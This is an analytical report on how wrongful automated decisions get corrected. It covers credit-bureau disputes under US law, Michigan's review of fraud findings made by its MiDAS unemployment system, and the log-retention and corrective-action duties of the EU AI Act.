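Corrections can also fail to reach the bureau. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a consumer whose card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her account. She alleges that her credit report still showed a growing balance and a charge-off, a debt the lender has written off as a loss. The court refused to dismiss her claims against the three bureaus. If she is right, the issuer had corrected its own decision, but other lenders kept seeing the uncorrected data.

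The same error can appear in more than one bureau's files, so the national bureaus must run an automated system that lets a furnisher who finds an error in one bureau's file report it to the others. The system only works when the furnisher finds the error, so if one bureau deletes an entry for its own reasons, the other two may keep it.

### The bank does not have to decide again

After the deletion, the car loan is still refused. The woman can have the bureau notify the bank, which received her report in February. This provision requires the bureau to send the notice but does not require the bank to act on it, so the refusal can stand even after the bank has the corrected data.

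She can apply again, and the bank will probably order a new report. By then the car may have been sold or interest rates may have risen. An employer that rejected her because of the debt will probably have hired someone else. She also has to request the notification, so she needs to know that the right exists and which companies saw the entry.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives some help to a bank that does want to reconsider. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A low score or the bank's "internal standards" is not specific enough. If the bank gave the woman "unpaid collection account" as the reason, a clerk who receives the bureau's notice can see that the reason no longer applies. As the FTC explained to Congress, lenders that refuse credit because of a credit report must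 also notify the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

Regulation B has no exemption for AI models, so a bank whose model combines several hundred inputs still has to work out which ones mainly caused a refusal. Two methods of ranking inputs can give different answers. The effect of a correction can be tested more directly by running the same version of the model again without the wrong entry. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, did this in the FTC's research. Removing the $487 collection raised the consumer's score from 576 to 607, which crossed a lending threshold. When the debt came back, his score returned to 576.

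The bank needs its old records for such a test. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, along with the recorded information they used and the reasons they gave. It does not specifically list the model version, so a bank could keep everything on the list and still be unable to repeat the calculation.

The two time limits are also mismatched. If a bureau deletes a debt seven months after a bank refuses an application, the bank must keep the application for another 18 months, but the consumer can no longer require the bureau to tell the bank about the deletion.

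### Whether reinvestigation works

The best data on the process are old and come from a study the FTC published in 2012. For that study, 1,001 consumers went through their three credit reports with a researcher. The researchers wrote dispute letters for anyone who found a potentially material error, meaning one that could affect a credit score, and later ordered the reports again.

Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something and 206 (21%) got at least one change. The changes altered the scores of 129 people, raising 120 and lowering nine. The increases moved 52 people, or 5% of all participants, into a better risk category, where a lender might offer a lower rate.

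The study treated an error as confirmed when the bureau changed the entry. This definition is practical, but it relies on the process whose quality is in question. A bureau may delete a correct entry because the furnisher cannot verify it, or keep a wrong one because the furnisher confirms it. The researchers also could not determine whether the bureau or the furnisher had caused an error. Because they drafted the letters, the participants' disputes were probably clearer than most.

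In the follow-up, researchers ordered new reports for 202 of the 206 people whose reports had changed. Two of them (1%) had a deleted entry back in their file, or two of 864 entries (0.2%). With so few cases, the true share of consumers could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.5%. Both said nobody had told them about the reinsertion, though the FTC acknowledges that they may have overlooked or forgotten a letter.

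In an earlier survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, 13% of consumers who remembered getting an error removed said that it had come back, a much higher figure. The FTC's method is better because it compared actual reports, but it checked only once, in autumn 2012, after disputes in early 2011. It would have missed a debt that a new collector began reporting in 2013. The survey covered errors that people remembered from any earlier year.

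The researchers also interviewed 121 people who had at least one dispute that did not lead to a change. By then, 37 accepted that the bureau had been right, and 84 still thought that at least one entry was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up, most often because the error seemed unimportant or they were not interested in pursuing it. A bureau therefore cannot treat the absence of a second dispute as evidence that it settled the first one correctly. Among the 56 people who remembered hearing from the bureau, about half said that it gave no explanation. (The FTC gives the number as 29 in its summary and 27 in its table.)

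The industry has since changed e-OSCAR. According to the FTC, furnishers now receive the documents that consumers send and must look at them before completing an investigation. The follow-up study cannot show whether this helped, because its participants filed their disputes before the change. The FTC also sensibly advised consumers to keep checking their reports after a successful dispute, but this leaves the effectiveness check to consumers, who have the least access to the system.

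More recent evidence comes mainly from complaints. Goodwin Procter's *Credit Reporting* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 70,000 credit reporting complaints in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025. Consumers complained most often about inaccurate information, and some said that bureaus had failed to check what furnishers told them or had taken longer than 30 days.

The nearly sevenfold rise in complaints may have come from people learning how to complain, or from credit repair firms filing in bulk. Errors cannot have become seven times as common if about a fifth of consumers still had correctable errors in 2023. Having someone outside the bureau examine the documents from a random sample of disputes that furnishers had rejected would be more informative than counting complaints. Bureaus should already have some of the material, because the law requires them to review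 complaints that the regulator forwards from people who have already disputed an entry, and to keep records of the outcome for a reasonable time.

### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, mainly alleging that the company's investigations often consist of sending a dispute to the furnisher and adopting its answer. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Experian did not always pass on consumers' documents and accepted answers that were improbable on their face or came from furnishers it had reason to distrust. The original complaint (CFPB, 2025) also alleges missed deadlines and confusing notices of results.

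If the allegations are true, Experian's records would show that two companies had checked a debt when only one had. Similarly, if a code reviewer approves every patch that passes the tests, the records would show two checks when only the tests had checked the patch.

Experian (2025) denies this, calling the lawsuit "completely without merit" and contrary to long-standing regulatory and judicial precedent. The company told Fortune that it takes great steps to investigate every dispute thoroughly. Law360 reported that Experian described the case in court as an "attempt to legislate through enforcement". Much depends on what makes a reinvestigation "reasonable", a word that the dispute provision does not define. Sending every dispute back to its source is cheap and may settle simple cases, such as a payment posted to the wrong month, but it is a poor method when the source made the mistake.

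The CFPB kept this case after the new administration took over, though it dropped six other enforcement actions on credit reporting, according to Goodwin Procter. The judge refused its request for a pause in March 2025. In May she allowed the claims about reinvestigation and reinsertion to go ahead in principle but dismissed two counts of unfair practices, as Orrick (2025) reported. She also found some claims too old, and the CFPB amended its complaint twice.

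In October 2025, the judge rejected Experian's latest attempt to have claims dismissed as too late. In January 2026, she struck out its separate defence of laches (unreasonable delay), according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging evidence in July 2026, as the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* shows. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

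### When the score itself is wrong

The dispute process deals with entries in a credit file, so it helps much less when the entries are right but the software miscalculates the score. *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* (Koo, 2026) reports that a coding error at Equifax sent wrong scores to lenders for three weeks in 2022. A consumer whose score was wrong in those weeks might have found nothing in her report to dispute.

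Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million, and about 4 million people may be eligible (Ayers, 2026, *Equifax Agrees to $100 Million Settlement Over Credit Score Error*). If all of them claimed, each would receive about $25 before legal costs. The settlement compensates people but does not reverse any refusals, and by August 2026 many refusals would have been hard to review. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records for 25 months, so even for a notice sent on the last day of 2022, that period ended in January 2025, about a year and a half before the settlement. Lenders may have kept their records for longer, but a bulk review like Michigan's for unemployment benefits would have had to start much sooner.

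Banks also have guidance on faulty models. The main text was SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). One of the other two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

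The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and conventional machine learning. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new, although banks should still have suitable controls for them. The regulators plan to ask for comments on the subject. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, so it probably wouldn't cover Wells Fargo's calculation error.

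The guidance recommends validating a scoring model, generally before first use, then monitoring it and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of borrowers in one score band will default, and 7% do. The bank should then consider adjusting the model, recalibrating it so that its predictions match the outcomes, or building a new one. These are all system fixes, and the guidance doesn't mention going back to the people the faulty model refused.

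Comparing predictions with outcomes also misses wrongful rejections, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. If a model wrongly rejects people with a certain kind of debt on their reports, the bank will see no defaults or repayments from them, and its figures may look excellent. The bank needs other evidence to find these errors.

When a bureau notifies a bank that it has deleted an entry, the bank could log the notice against the refusal it concerns, rescore the application without the entry, and count the reversals by furnisher (the company that reported the entry). If one collector accounted for 12 of the 15 reversals in a month, the bank could search its retained applications for other people refused over that collector's entries. Most of those people will never have asked for a notice, and the bank would have to check with the bureau before assuming that their entries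 were wrong too.

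## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: reviewing decisions in bulk

In 2016 and 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to review more than 60,000 fraud findings, most of them made by a computer system called MiDAS. The agency published separate results for findings the computer made alone and findings in which staff took part. Such a comparison is rare. It looks like a test of human involvement, but it is a much weaker test than it appears from the headline figures.

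The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was conventional software that followed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." A contractor wrote the code, but the agency controlled the rules.

### From a wage mismatch to a penalty

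MiDAS started work on 1 October 2013. The same court's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how it handled a case:

1. It compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the benefits the agency had paid.
2. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks.
3. If a claimant seemed to have drawn benefits while earning, it sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
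4. If no answer came, it found that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
5. It demanded the overpaid benefits, interest of 1% a month and a penalty of four times the overpayment, or usually twice if the overpayment was below $500.
6. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

If someone earned $5,200 in January, then lost her job and drew benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter, MiDAS would credit her with $400 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have hidden nine weeks of work. The notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, listed wages of $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. The identical amounts show how MiDAS calculated wages, but they don't prove Cole innocent,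 because she later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement.

An honest reporting method could also cause a mismatch. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

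Answering the questionnaire was not much safer than ignoring it. It asked claimants why they had felt entitled to benefits, and three of the eight possible answers, including "I needed the money", led to a fraud finding even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so many questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails announcing the questionnaires did not mention fraud.

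### How the agency reviewed its findings

Claimants sued state officials in federal court in April 2015 (*Zynda v. Arwood*), and in August the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. In 2016, it reviewed cases that the computer had decided alone. In January 2017, it extended the review to cases in which the computer had flagged potential fraud but staff had later become involved and contacted the claimant (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017).

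The review covered every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. Claimants did not have to complain or apply, which mattered because many of those affected did not know about the finding.

The agency's own staff reviewed the decisions. They asked whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether he or she had tried to commit fraud, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a missing answer, the District Court noted. They also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, because the US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) adds that employers were often hard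 to persuade.

According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In other cases, it lacked the evidence to support the finding. The reversal rate is therefore best read as the share of fraud accusations that the agency could not support on review, rather than the share of claimants who had done nothing wrong.

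### Why the published rates differ

| Group of cases | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, results to January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, final results, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, results to May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Some staff involvement, final results, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers had overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462, which gives the 93% figure. The computer-only group then nearly doubled, and its reversal rate fell to 85%. If the final group includes the first 22,427 cases, reviewers must have reversed about 74% of the cases added later. The staff group shrank from about 28,000 to 22,589 over the same period, so the agency may have moved some cases from one group to the other.

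Another Associated Press (2017) story gives a reversal rate of 44% for May 2017, but the agency's page gives 47.5%, which matches its counts of 6,872 reversals in 14,454 cases. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) gives an 85% rate for all fraud findings, but that was the rate for the computer-only group. The rate for both groups together was about 70%.

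A separate figure, 92%, is the share of appeals that did not end with the fraud finding affirmed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) takes it from a state audit, which found that only 8% were affirmed. The figure cannot be applied to all fraud findings, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and some appeals end without a ruling on the facts.

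The number of people involved is uncertain. The District Court counted 67,740 individuals in a state spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet probably listed cases rather than people. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases and appeals had resolved another 4,955, for a total of 67,739, and the agency says these cases involved 49,910 people.

### What "human involvement" meant

Unsupported findings were less common in cases with human involvement (44%) than in cases without it (85%), but the difference may not be due to that involvement, because nobody assigned the cases to the two groups at random. Staff had contacted the claimants in the first of these groups, while many claimants in the other had never answered. Reviewers overturned every finding based on a missing answer, so the group with many missing answers would have a high reversal rate whether or not staff were better than the computer at recognising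 fraud.

The agency's figures show how large this effect could be. By May 2017, 72% of the reversals in the staff group were due to averaged wages. With those cases excluded, reviewers had reversed about 20% of the group. If missing answers and averaged wages decided 81% of the computer-only cases, and reviewers reversed all of those and 20% of the others, the overall reversal rate would be 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.20 ≈ 85%, even if human judgement had brought no benefit. The 81% is an assumption, but the Department of Labor found that most of the fraud cases it examined came from unreturned questionnaires.

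MiDAS may instead have passed the harder cases to investigators, in which case judging staff by the 44% figure may underrate them. The reviewers, who worked for the same agency, may also have hesitated to overturn a colleague's decision.

The grouping is doubtful. The agency counted 40,195 findings as resolved by computer. But according to the District Court, it also estimated that only about 14.8% of all fraud findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication", which would be about 10,000. The two figures are consistent only if the agency used two definitions of an automatic decision.

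The MiDAS log shows why the definitions could differ so much. Each stage of a case was marked with either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that the computer had moved the case on. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers Pak had given on paper in 2012 and opened an investigation. About four hours later, the case moved from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed", a change marked "batch". One agency employee testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication, and another swore that she had decided the case herself. In Kristen Mendyk's case, the last two changes came seconds apart, outside office hours, and both were marked "batch", but the agency's witness attributed the findings to an examiner.

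Even when people made the decision, they applied the same logic trees. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every relevant entry except one, and the examiner swore that his manager had approved the finding. The finding was still based on her not answering a questionnaire, which had gone to an address where she said she probably no longer lived. Staff here had a rule that produced the wrong answer, whereas the physicians in the automation bias experiments were free to reject wrong advice.

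A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that examiners review the computer's proposed decisions. Under its plan, examiners would need a manager's approval to disagree with a decision but not to agree with it. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under this design, examiners would probably have approved many decisions and rejected few.

An employee's name in the log was not good evidence that a finding was sound. Staff had taken part in 22,589 cases, and the agency could not support the findings in about 9,900 of them when it reviewed them.

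### Refunds, settlements and the wait for a correction

In January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money over these findings until staff had reviewed each case, affirmed the finding and sent a new notice, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The *Zynda* parties settled on 2 February, and the agency agreed to review the automatic findings. By August, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

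Only 13% of the staff-group reversals up to May led to a refund. In many of the other cases, there was nothing to refund because the agency had never collected the penalty. In July, prosecutors dropped criminal charges and arrest warrants against 186 people, although they could refile them after reviewing the files more closely (WKAR, 2017).

Court records show how long four claimants waited.

| Claimant | Finding | Reversal | Wait |
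|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | 3 December 2014 | 30 September 2015 | 10 months |
| Teddy Broe | 15 July 2014 | 4 November 2015 | 16 months |
| Patti Jo Cahoo | 27 May 2015 | About 3 February 2017 | 20 months |
| Michelle Davison | 15 January 2015 | 8 May 2017 | 28 months |

All four went to court, so they are not a typical sample. Bauserman protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund while the protest was pending and only later read the information he had sent. Cahoo's debt of $35,475, including a penalty of $28,380, was still in dispute in January 2017, when the agency asked a bankruptcy court not to discharge it. About a month later, the agency's reviewers overturned the finding behind the debt, so the collection staff evidently had not waited for them.

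Refunds did not undo harms such as bankruptcy. Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015, seeking damages for himself and others. A state appeals court held that the claims were too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit ran from the first seizure of property, which meant that Bauserman's and Broe's claims were on time but a third claimant's was not. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the court's seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for this kind of violation of their constitutional rights, because no other adequate remedy existed. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which she saw no right to damages in this case. Bridge Michigan dates the state's payout to autumn 2022.

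### The records that the look-back needed

The agency could find every case because MiDAS had stored the fraud findings with their dates, and it could calculate refunds because it knew what it had collected. The stage log showed where the computer had acted. Login records showed that someone had opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, which weakened her claim that she had known nothing about it.

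The most important missing records were those of weekly wages. Without them, a reviewer could not tell whether someone had worked while drawing benefits. By 2017, the work in question was up to ten years old. Government Technology reports that MiDAS had reopened cases from as far back as 2007 and that staff struggled with data converted from the old system.

The files also lacked any reasoning about intent, because MiDAS could not assess it. The log recorded human involvement only when an employee edited a file, for example by typing in an address, so it missed employees who read the whole file and changed nothing. Recording what employees had read and decided would have made the comparison between the two groups far more useful.

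Reviewers also needed current addresses to tell people the result. The agency sent Mendyk a redetermination in October 2016, but the letter came back as undeliverable, like several earlier ones.

The District Court refused to let the claimants in Cahoo's case sue as a class, partly because different faults had affected different people. It thought a class action might have suited one group, those found guilty solely because they had not returned the questionnaire. If each finding had included a code for its cause, lawyers and reviewers could have sorted the cases into such groups from the start.

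### Whether the repaired process worked

Employees have made the fraud findings since August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on mismatches that a computer identifies. These changes fixed the procedure, but to show that they also fixed the outcomes, outside examiners would have to decide a random sample of later findings from scratch.

The agency's August 2017 release describes better training and clearer letters but gives no reversal rate for findings made after the change. The closest figure is for the year to September 2016, when judges reversed or modified 41% of agency decisions. That figure covers all kinds of appeal, including appeals against older decisions.

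Later reports are mixed. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that the agency had cleared a claimant, Christian, of fraud but was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an old debt. Her lawyer said people called him every day with similar problems.

During the pandemic, the system had the opposite problem. From 5 April to 19 May 2020, it could send a first payment before the fraud-screening software had processed the claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency lists this fault with the date it reordered the steps, but the entry does not record what effect the change had.

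A state audit in December 2023 found that the agency had set penalties too low and paid people who were dead or in prison, according to WEMU (2024). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) replied that the problems were more than three years old and blamed its ageing computer system, which was still MiDAS. The audit mainly shows how well the agency caught and punished fraud. A full check would have to measure both missed fraud and false accusations, because an agency can miss more fraud and still accuse fewer innocent people.

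In November 2022, the state chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a $78 million replacement, the agency said in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023). A new platform, MiUI, has since gone live after a week-long shutdown to transfer records. CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* describes it as the successor to MiWAM, the online accounts where MiDAS had posted its questionnaires. The agency's director warned that people who could not file during the shutdown might get a late-filing notice, and said staff would resolve the problem.

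Under MiDAS, missing a deadline could lead to a fraud finding, so the agency should test how MiUI handles a false "late" notice. The agency also has an unusually good set of test cases in the roughly 44,000 findings that its reviewers reversed. It could run those claims through MiUI and count how many the new system marks as fraud without evidence of intent. The test should also include the findings that reviewers upheld, because otherwise a system that never flagged fraud would pass.

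## The EU AI Act: logs, corrective action and how long records last

In 2017, Michigan's agency could still review fraud findings from 2013 because MiDAS had stored them. The EU AI Act may allow an organisation to delete the log of a similar decision after six months. The Act requires most of the material for a correction record, but it divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system, as an employer does when it buys software to screen job applicants.

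These duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, and the uses listed in the Act's Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Others belong to products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

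The amendment postponed logging, record keeping and corrective action, but not monitoring after sale (Article 72), incident reports (Article 73) or explanations of decisions (Article 86). The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But the amendment also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so these three articles seem to have nothing to apply to before December 2027.

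A system already on the market by the new dates stays exempt from the duties for high-risk systems unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This gives providers of old systems a reason to choose small patches over thorough repairs, because a redesign would make all those duties apply.

### The five links in the Act

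The table groups the duties by the links of a correction record. It is based on the full text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Link | What the Act requires, and of whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The provider builds in automatic logging (Article 12); provider and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Which fields to log, for most systems |
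| Error | The deployer monitors the system (Article 26(5)); the provider collects data on its performance (Article 72) | Any link from an error to a logged decision |
| Cause | The provider investigates if the system presents a risk (Article 20) or after a serious incident (Article 73) | The causes of ordinary errors |
| Fix | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system (Article 20) and keeps its documentation for ten years (Article 18) | Any link from a change to the error behind it |
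| Verification status | The provider documents its tests and monitors whether the system still complies (Article 72) | Evidence that a particular fix worked |

An invented case shows how the duties work. A vendor starts selling a CV-screening program on 3 January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The program counts "since 2019" as one year of work, so on 10 January it rejects an applicant who has about nine years' experience for a job that requires three.

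The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the program to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. RGPD's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the program after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. A log that recorded every rejection without the applicant's name or number could probably serve all three purposes, but nobody could use it to find the people the program had wrongly rejected.

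The Act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists them: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A CV-screening log therefore does not need to identify the recruiter. Although the Act does not explicitly require it, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging dataset versions and an identifier for the run that produced the model, so that engineers can trace a bad output back to the training data.

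The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a wrong decision is not necessarily a breach. A program that wrongly rejects 3% of applicants might well comply. The employer has to inform the vendor about the program's performance "where relevant", which gives the employer considerable discretion over which complaints to pass on.

The duty to investigate causes is also limited. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, it applies when the provider learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 73 adds a duty to investigate serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Misreading "since 2019" would probably count only if it caused something like illegal discrimination, which could happen if applicants from one ethnic group used the phrase much more often than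 others.

A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less time for the most serious ones. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The European Commission's *Article 73* bars the provider, until it has informed the authorities, from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The simplest way to comply is to preserve the faulty version and experiment on a copy.

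### Whether anyone must show that a fix worked

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately take corrective action to make it comply, or withdraw, disable or recall it. If an update fails to fix the breach, the duty continues. But the article does not require the provider to test whether the action worked or to record the result. The quality standard for medical devices, by contrast, has a separate step for reviewing whether corrective action was effective.

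Other provisions partly fill this gap. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports and a description of relevant changes to the system. A fix should therefore leave some evidence of verification before release. After release, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data that let it evaluate whether the system still complies.

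The provider can satisfy this with figures for the whole system, but those figures can hide a failed fix or a regression. To find out whether the update worked, the vendor has to check CVs that contain phrases like "since 2019" separately.

The monitoring plan that Article 72 requires would be a good place for this check, and the European Commission has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. An entry in the vendor's plan might look like this:

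```
ACTION      CA-7: version 5.1, released 6 November 2028
FAULT       "since 2019" read as one year of work
MEASURE     200 random rejections a month; a recruiter
            counts the years of experience by hand
BEFORE      9 of 200 wrong because of this fault
WORKED IF   0 of 800 over four months
REOPEN IF   one case appears, in the sample or elsewhere
```

Before the update, the fault affected 4.5% of the sampled rejections. If the update had prevented only 90% of these errors, a sample of 800 rejections would have had about a 97% chance of containing at least one.

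The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises some systems directly, and the 2026 amendment gave it more detailed powers over them. A company that the Office finds in breach must describe the measures it has taken, but the amendment does not specify that the description must include evidence of their effect.

The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company and close the case. It must reject commitments that it considers unable to ensure effective compliance, so it has to predict whether they will work. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. If a company installs the promised update on time but the update does not work, the AI Office would probably have to treat the failure as a material change in the facts to reopen the case, and a lawyer could dispute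 that.

Bias is a special case because the evidence can be too sensitive to keep. The amended Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health data, to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that deletes the data on the day it releases a fix cannot use them to check the system afterwards. Providers would do better to treat the bias as corrected only after the effectiveness check, and then keep anonymous totals for each group.

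### A fault found after the logs have gone

The applicant rejected on 10 January doesn't complain, because she has no reason to suspect the program. The employer deletes each log entry after six months.

| Date in 2028 | Event | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | The vendor starts selling version 5.0 | It keeps the documentation until January 2038 |
| 10 January | The program rejects the applicant | The program logs the event |
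| 10 July | The employer deletes the entry | Nothing more; the six-month minimum has passed |
| 16 October | A recruiter notices the fault on another CV and tells the vendor | The vendor must correct the program if the fault puts it in breach |
| 6 November | The vendor releases version 5.1 and informs the employers that use the program | Nothing for people it has already rejected |

On 16 October, the log goes back only to 16 April, so the entry for the applicant's rejection is gone. If the program made the error at a steady rate from 3 January, the employer has lost the entries for 104 of the 287 days, or 36% of the wrongful rejections. If it waits for the update before suspending deletion, it loses another three weeks of entries. The first entry in the correction record should therefore be an order to stop deleting log entries.

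The amendment lets the AI Office order companies to keep data and documents, but only for systems it supervises. These are mostly systems built by the maker of the underlying general-purpose model or integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. Even for these systems, its powers cover the organisation using the system only if that organisation is also the provider or part of the provider's corporate group. The AI Office therefore could not order an ordinary employer to keep its logs, though a national authority may be able to.

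In 2035, the vendor will still have to be able to show an inspector how version 5.0 was designed and tested. But the documentation does not identify the people that version 5.0 rejected. The vendor might also be unable to rerun that version, because Article 18 does not list a working copy among the things to keep.

The employer can do without the log if it has kept the CVs. It could run them all through version 5.1 and have a recruiter read those whose result changed. If it has deleted the CVs too, it can only publish a notice inviting applicants to reapply, and most of them will never see it. Article 20 does not require such a notice either. It requires the vendor to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers, but not job applicants.

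The search can also be harder if the program runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may hold all the log entries while the employer knows which vacancies and applicants they concern. The employer's contract should include the right to search the log, because the employer would have little bargaining power after discovering a fault.

### How long is long enough

Six months is a minimum. Both retention articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that an employer that recruits once a year should keep its logs for longer. The Act gives no method for choosing the period. If a fault causes errors at a steady rate for *D* months before anyone notices, and logs are kept for *R* months, the share of affected cases still available for a look-back is *R*/*D*, up to 100%.

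| Time before anyone notices | Share left with 6 months of logs | Share left with 24 months of logs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 25% | 100% |
| 60 months | 10% | 40% |

Keeping logs for six months would have been more than enough for Anthropic's bugs of August 2025, which engineers found within weeks, but Wells Fargo's calculation error went unrepaired for about five years. Michigan's automatic fraud findings ended in August 2015. If their logs had been kept for only six months, every entry would have been deleted by the time the agency extended its review in January 2017.

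Other laws may require longer or shorter retention. Banks, for instance, have to keep AI logs as part of their records under financial services law. The GDPR, however, forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than the purpose it is used for requires, and the AI Act allows other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, to override the six-month minimum. An employer therefore can't keep every CV for ten years in case someone discovers a fault.

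It could instead keep a small index for longer than the full log:

```
6 MONTHS    full log, CV, extracted text
24 MONTHS   application number, date, program version,
            years of experience as read, result, email address
ON A FAULT  suspend deletion for the versions concerned
```

The index contains enough information to find and write to people whom the program credited with too little experience. It is still personal data, so the employer has to justify keeping it for 24 months, restrict access and delete the entries on time. Storage would cost little, since an index of 100,000 applications would take up about 100 megabytes at one kilobyte per entry.

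### What the rejected applicant can ask for

The AI Act mainly deals with repairing systems, so the applicant has to rely largely on the GDPR to get the decision corrected. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. If the employer's files still credit her with one year of experience, the employer must correct the figure, but Article 16 does not require it to consider her for the job again.

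Under Article 19, the employer must also tell everyone it gave the wrong figure to, such as a recruitment agency, about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She does not have to request this, whereas the woman with the wrong phone bill on her US credit report had to ask the bureau to notify the bank. To notify recipients, the employer needs a record of who received the figure. The agency does not have to reverse any decision it based on the wrong figure.

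Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. If a recruiter approved the rejection, the employer may argue that the decision was not solely automated. Michigan's logs showed that an employee's name can be weak evidence of human involvement, so the employer's log should record whether the recruiter opened the CV.

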